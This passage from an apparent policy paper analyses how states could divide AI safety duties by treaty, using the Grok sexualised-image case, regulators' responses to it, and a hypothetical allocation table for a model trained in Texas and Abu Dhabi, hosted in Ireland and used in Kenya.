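Membership is limited too, and the published lists differ. The Dutch government names nine states, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports a Canadian list of six states and ten companies and notes that others can still join, which may explain the difference. The United States and China are on neither list, so the home governments of most leading developers have made no commitment under the call. The call does mention cross-border harm, though, and its signatories could turn it into a working system fairly quickly if each named a contact and they agreed on a 72-hour deadline.

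### The Grok images

The Grok case shows what happens when an investigation has no lead. Grok is a chatbot made by the American company xAI and built into the social network X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how, in late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get the chatbot to alter photographs of real people with a simple request. People used it to undress women and children in these images and put them in sexual poses.

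Vergnolle gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample, so the true number could be lower or higher, and "at least" is too strong. The problem was still obviously large.

X limited image generation on its network to paying users on 9 January. Regulators had begun to act by 14 January, when X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people on the network to show them in revealing clothes. X also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal.

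| Date in 2026 | Regulator | Action and legal basis | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Indonesia's communications ministry | Blocked Grok under a 2020 regulation on prohibited online content | Restored access on 1 February, under supervision, after X promised safeguards |
| 11 January | Malaysia's communications regulator | Blocked Grok under the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards |
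| By 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's media regulator | Opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act | Still issuing updates in October; no final decision apparent |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI, then ordered it on 16 January to stop, citing laws on sexual images and unfair business practices | No judgment or settlement apparent |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and reduce risks | Still open |
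| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Opened an inquiry into X's Irish company under the GDPR | No decision apparent |

Indonesia and Malaysia, which blocked Grok, got a response much faster than the other states got a decision. Indonesia's block lasted 22 days and Malaysia's 12. Before its block, Malaysia had sent the companies formal notices, and it said their replies relied too heavily on users reporting abuse. It is hard to tell how much the blocks contributed to the response, because X was also under pressure from Europe, California and its own users. The fault remained after access was restored, as journalists who tested Grok in early February could still get it to produce some sexualised images of real people.

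Blocking also cuts off people who use the chatbot for ordinary purposes, and anyone can get around it with a VPN. More seriously, an Indonesian block does little to protect a person in Jakarta if someone in London can still upload that person's photograph. But a state of use may have no better option in the first week, and Indonesia and Malaysia both lifted their blocks fairly quickly.

The slower regulators can impose larger penalties. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) published its October update on the Grok case with an assessment of how X handles reports of hate and terrorist content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that X had become faster at handling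 these reports but that serious concerns remained. Ofcom therefore had continuing access to X on several subjects, which a temporary investigator would lack.

Vergnolle argues that the Digital Services Act should have helped prevent the scandal, and treats the Commission's investigation as a test of whether the EU can enforce the Act. The Commission had not finished this investigation after ten months. A new EU ban on AI tools for undressing people, which took effect in the first week of December, may make future cases easier to prove.

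### What a single inquiry would have changed

The Grok case doesn't fit any simple test for the state of occurrence, and only the developer's state is clear. A user in Brazil might have altered a photograph of an Indonesian woman on computers in the United States, and people in fifty countries might have seen the result. Nobody knows who the first victim was. The United States may well have had the most victims because so many X users are there, but nobody has published a reliable count by country.

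Under the arrangement proposed above, the affected countries would have chosen a lead by mid-January, and xAI would have had to keep the version of Grok that produced the images. The lead could then have asked what had changed in December, what xAI had tested before releasing the feature, and whether anyone there had warned about it. None of the six regulators clearly had the job of answering all these questions. Britain and the EU were examining a social network, Ireland was examining the use of personal data, and California was enforcing its own laws. Ofcom said in February that the Online Safety Act did not let it investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images.

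A preliminary report in February could have helped governments that had neither blocked Grok nor opened an investigation, many of which had victims but no specialist staff. It could also have recommended a fix that applied everywhere. X tied part of its response to whether the images were illegal in each place, so a person's protection depended partly on where somebody else was using the tool.

Finding the cause would have been less useful than it is after an air crash, though, because anyone could see that Grok would undress people in images on request. An order to switch off the feature worldwide would have helped sooner, but an Annex 13 inquiry can only make recommendations.

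Replacing the national inquiries with a single one would also have done harm. Indonesia and Malaysia would have had to wait for whoever led it before blocking Grok. An investigation that does not assign blame cannot fine a company or prosecute the people who asked for the images, and a leader that was slow or friendly to X would have delayed justice everywhere. Countries also disagree about which images should be illegal, so one government could not have settled the legal questions for the rest.

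The inquiry should therefore have run alongside the national cases. Regulators could have used its technical findings, and what xAI's engineers told it would have had some protection, as witness statements do in aviation investigations. A treaty should also let any state block a model before the inquiry starts, provided it sends its reasons and evidence to the other states within, say, 48 hours. The block could lapse after 30 days unless the state showed that the danger remained. Indonesia and Malaysia would both have met that time limit, and a government using safety as a pretext for censorship would have had to keep justifying its block.

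## A full allocation for one model

A complete allocation for the hypothetical American model has to cover everything from the first notice of training to compensation for victims. The allocation in the table is also hypothetical. No treaty contains it, and its deadlines are suggestions.

The five countries keep their roles, all have joined the treaty, and none has transferred a duty to another. An American cloud company runs the data centre in Abu Dhabi. Kenyans get the banking software directly from the Brazilian firm, so Kenya is only a state of use. Some months after release, the software starts sending Kenyan users' money to thieves.

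| Duty | Responsible state | States to inform | Deadline | Who acts if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the training run and add up the reports from both sites | United States | All parties | Before the run starts | UAE, which reports the Abu Dhabi part |
| Check who is renting the Abu Dhabi computers | UAE | United States | Before the job starts | United States, through the American operator |
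| Secure the Abu Dhabi building | UAE | United States | From the first day it holds a copy of the weights; 72 hours to report a theft | United States, by ordering the company to leave the site |
| Secure the Texas building, and the company's software and remote access everywhere | United States | UAE and Ireland | The same | UAE or Ireland, by stopping the work on its own territory |
| Test and approve the model | United States | All parties | Before wide internal use; foreign institutes get 30 days to test before release | Nobody else can approve it, but each state may refuse it at home |
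| Secure the Irish building | Ireland | United States | As in Abu Dhabi | United States, by ordering the company to leave the site |
| Say where the model is running | United States | Ireland, Brazil and Kenya | Before the service starts or moves | Ireland |
| Approve and supervise the banking software | Brazil | Kenya and United States | Before sale, and before each change of model | Kenya, by suspending the software at home |
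| Collect reports of harm to customers | Kenya | Brazil and United States | 72 hours | Brazil, from complaints to the firm |
| Correct the software | Brazil | Kenya and United States | At once if customers are losing money | Kenya, by suspending the software at home |
| Correct the model | United States | All parties | 60 days for a draft decision, then 14 for objections | Each state of use, by suspending the model at home |
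| Switch off the Irish computers if the model is dangerous | Ireland | United States, Brazil and Kenya | Warning first, except in an emergency | United States, by an order to the company |
| Keep the faulty version of the model and its test records | United States | Kenya | The day it learns of the incident | Ireland, for any logs in the data centre |
| Lead the investigation | Kenya, if all the victims are there | United States, Brazil and Ireland | 30 days for a preliminary report | A state that the treaty's board chooses |
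| Compensate the victims' state | United States, which then recovers shares from the others | Brazil and Ireland | Not settled | Brazil in full, or Ireland up to its cap |

Most rows follow from which state can enter a building or give orders to a company. The roles of Abu Dhabi, Ireland and Kenya are the most likely to cause disputes.

### Abu Dhabi's part in a run mostly done in Texas

Only 30% of the training took place in Abu Dhabi, but the threshold applies to the whole run, so the UAE has to check the customer and secure the building. The site may hold a complete copy of the weights, and the duty to guard it lasts as long as the copy exists. The UAE has no part in approving the model.

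Present law would not produce the same allocation. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined AI rules as of 30 July in places that have no frontier developer. The only binding provisions they found in the UAE were two conditional bans in the data protection rules of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone in a different emirate from the data centre. They found no Emirati duty to report serious AI incidents.

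The study did not cover national security measures or rules on the physical security of data centres, so the UAE may well protect such sites in other ways. But other countries have no right to rely on that protection. American chip licences used to provide some assurance, but eight American companies have not needed them in the UAE since July.

European law might partly fill the gap. If the company also sells the model in the EU, it must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The wording does not limit this duty to buildings in Europe. However, the duty would fall on the company, and EU officials could not inspect the Abu Dhabi site without Emirati consent.

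### Ireland's part when the users are in Kenya

Ireland must secure the building and be ready to switch off the computers. It does not have to judge the model or the banking software, even though computers in Ireland generate every answer a Kenyan customer receives.

The EU's AI Act probably gives Ireland no such duty. Under *Article 2*, as amended in July 2026, the Act covers a provider that places a general-purpose model on the market "in the Union", which means making it available on the EU market for the first time. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* quotes the definition of "making available", which is supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The American company supplies its model to a firm in Brazil, which supplies software to people in Kenya, so nobody in the EU receives either the model or the software.

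Another ground covers foreign companies whose systems' output is used in the EU. Here, Kenyans use output sent from Ireland. According to *Recital 22*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this ground is meant to protect people located in the EU, so it would be odd to stretch it to protect Kenyans.

Lawyers at the African firm ENS take the opposite view in Afriwise's *Extraterritorial Application of the EU AI Act*. They considered a very similar case, with an Australian provider, a Namibian customer and computers in the EU, and concluded that the hosting arrangement itself places the system on the EU market. They did not explain which words of the Act lead to that result, and the definition of placing on the market does not mention where the computers are.

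The European Commission offers them some help, because it treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes essential for providing a service to third parties, and does not say that those third parties must be in Europe. The Act also applies to an AI system that a company supplies for its "own use in the Union", as an annotated copy of *Article 2* shows, and to deployers located there. If an Irish subsidiary ran the service, someone could argue that it was using the system in Ireland. The better reading is still that the Act does not apply, because the service is for customers elsewhere, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

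In practice the company would probably sell the same model in France or Germany too, and the Act would then clearly cover it. The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will do so. That deadline is later than the table requires, because the training run could already have started by then.

Even then, Ireland would not get the role it has in the table. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on models. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the office must pass incident reports on the high-risk systems it supervises to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is located. If the American company had its representative in Brussels, Belgium would receive a report about a system running in Ireland, and Ireland might not. European cybersecurity law covers many data centres, but it does not entitle Kenya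 to a warning.

### What Kenya can demand

Kenya's rights in the table do not depend on how much Kenyans spend on AI. When the money starts to disappear, Kenya can ask Brazil for the software's test results in Swahili and Ireland for the logs. It can ask the United States which version of the model was running that day. It leads the investigation because all the victims are Kenyan. It can claim the whole loss from the United States without first proving whether the model or the software was at fault.

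It cannot demand a special Kenyan version of the model, a copy of the weights or a veto over the American approval. It can suspend the software on its own, provided it sends the other parties its reasons within 48 hours. Suspension would stop further losses but leave customers without the software.

Kenya has almost none of these rights today. Its first AI bill would have created an AI Commissioner with powers to register systems, audit them and investigate complaints (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). Fines could have reached 5 million shillings (roughly $39,000) or a percentage of turnover, and some offences would have carried up to two years in prison. The Senate's technology committee thought this too harsh for a young industry. It recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends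 Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*).

The committee had a point, because many Kenyan AI companies are small startups that adapt free models and would have had to comply with the same law as large foreign companies. The bill would also have been hard to enforce against a Brazilian firm with no property in Kenya, and it could not have obliged the American government to do anything. A treaty could give Kenya rights against the states that supervise the large companies without putting the same burden on its startups.

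Kenya still has its Data Protection Act of 2019, which Ngugi says covers automated decisions to some extent. The government's 2025 AI strategy also promised a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Schwab and colleagues found that the channel was not yet operating.

Brazilian law would not help much either. A general AI bill has been before Brazil's legislature for more than three years. It would require some companies to report serious incidents, but a regulator would set the deadline later. Outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions in the study had a binding rule in force that made AI providers report serious incidents. The study did not cover American or Chinese law.

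### Changing one fact at a time

**Relations between Washington and Abu Dhabi break down.** The UAE remains responsible for the building, because nobody else can enter it. Only the cells that name the United States as the fallback change, because an American order to the cloud company has little effect if Emirati police control the machines. The UAE may stop sending reports to Washington, so it should also send them to the treaty's secretariat. The two governments should keep warning each other about dangerous faults, whatever sanctions they impose.

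If the break came during training, the company could leave fairly cheaply. Suppose the run was meant to take 100 days and the break came on day 50. Half of the 3×10^26 operations would remain, and Texas does about 2.1×10^24 a day:

1.5×10^26 ÷ (2.1×10^24) ≈ 71 days

The run would finish about three weeks late. But a complete copy of the half-trained model might still be in Abu Dhabi, and the United States should warn the other parties within 72 hours that it can no longer vouch for that copy.

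If the UAE had earlier transferred its inspections to the United States, the duty to inspect would also return to the UAE, or pass to the third state named in the agreement if the UAE could not do the work.

If the developer announces a move to Singapore, no cell in the table changes until the move meets the conditions of the lead-state rule. Singapore then replaces the United States in the rows on announcing training, approving and correcting the model, saying where it runs, and keeping the evidence. It also takes over the checks on the company's software and remote access.

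The United States keeps oversight of the Texas building because it is still a host state. It also remains the fallback for customer checks in Abu Dhabi, because the cloud company there has not moved. Any American investigation already open stays with the United States for up to six months. The compensation row is harder to fill in because the lead-state rule does not cover who pays if a version that the United States approved causes damage after the move. The treaty would need to specify this.

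Singapore could not take over approval under its present law. Schwab and colleagues found that neither Singapore nor any other jurisdiction they studied outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Singapore would have to pass a law first, and until then the United States would stay responsible.

**The company publishes the weights.** The approval row changes before publication. The United States has to decide whether to allow publication, and the model must first be in service for 90 days without published weights. After publication, guarding the buildings in Texas, Abu Dhabi and Ireland no longer keeps this model's weights secret, though the sites may hold other models.

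The United States can still make the company correct its own version and warn everyone else. Each state where a business runs or offers another copy becomes responsible for correcting that copy. Ireland can switch off the computers it hosts, but the Brazilian firm could run its own copy in São Paulo by the next morning, and Brazil would then be the host state too. Nobody could keep a full list of where the model was running.

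If the company supplied the model in the EU, releasing it as open source would not exempt the company from the AI Act's obligations. Article 2 exempts many open-source AI systems, but that exemption refers only to systems, not models. The European Commission says that open-source models with systemic risk must meet all the obligations, and the Act would presume that a model at 3×10^26 FLOP has such risk. A firm that changed the model enough to become a provider itself would have to document only its own changes.

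If a fault harms people in Kenya and Brazil on the same day, Kenya no longer leads the investigation automatically, and the two countries have seven days to agree on a lead. Kenya would be the better choice, because Brazil approved the software and would be investigating its own work. Each country collects reports from its own people and can claim compensation.

The reports also have to be collected in one place. If 200 people lost money in each country, both regulators might treat the losses as ordinary fraud. Schwab and colleagues found that none of their twenty jurisdictions had created a body to combine reports from different models or deployments, so nobody was in a position to notice a harm that becomes clear only in the total. In the table, the United States receives both sets of reports. If the Brazilian victims had used a different firm's product from the other victims, that would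 suggest the problem was in the model both products shared, and the United States would have to start correcting it. Brazil would still have to act first if all the victims had used the same product.

### Questions for judging an allocation

These questions apply to any proposed division of duties, including this one:

1. Does every duty have exactly one responsible state? The exception is the duty to warn, which every state has once it knows of a danger.
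2. Can that state physically perform the duty? Ireland can lock a building, but it cannot retrain the model.
3. Can it make the company obey without another government's help?
4. Does it have a reason to do the work when the people it protects live abroad?
5. Could the company change the responsible state by moving some files or registering a subsidiary?
6. If the responsible state does nothing, who acts, and after how many days?
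7. Does somebody see the whole training run and all the reports of harm?
8. Which duties could anyone still perform if a host government kept the computers, or if the weights became public?
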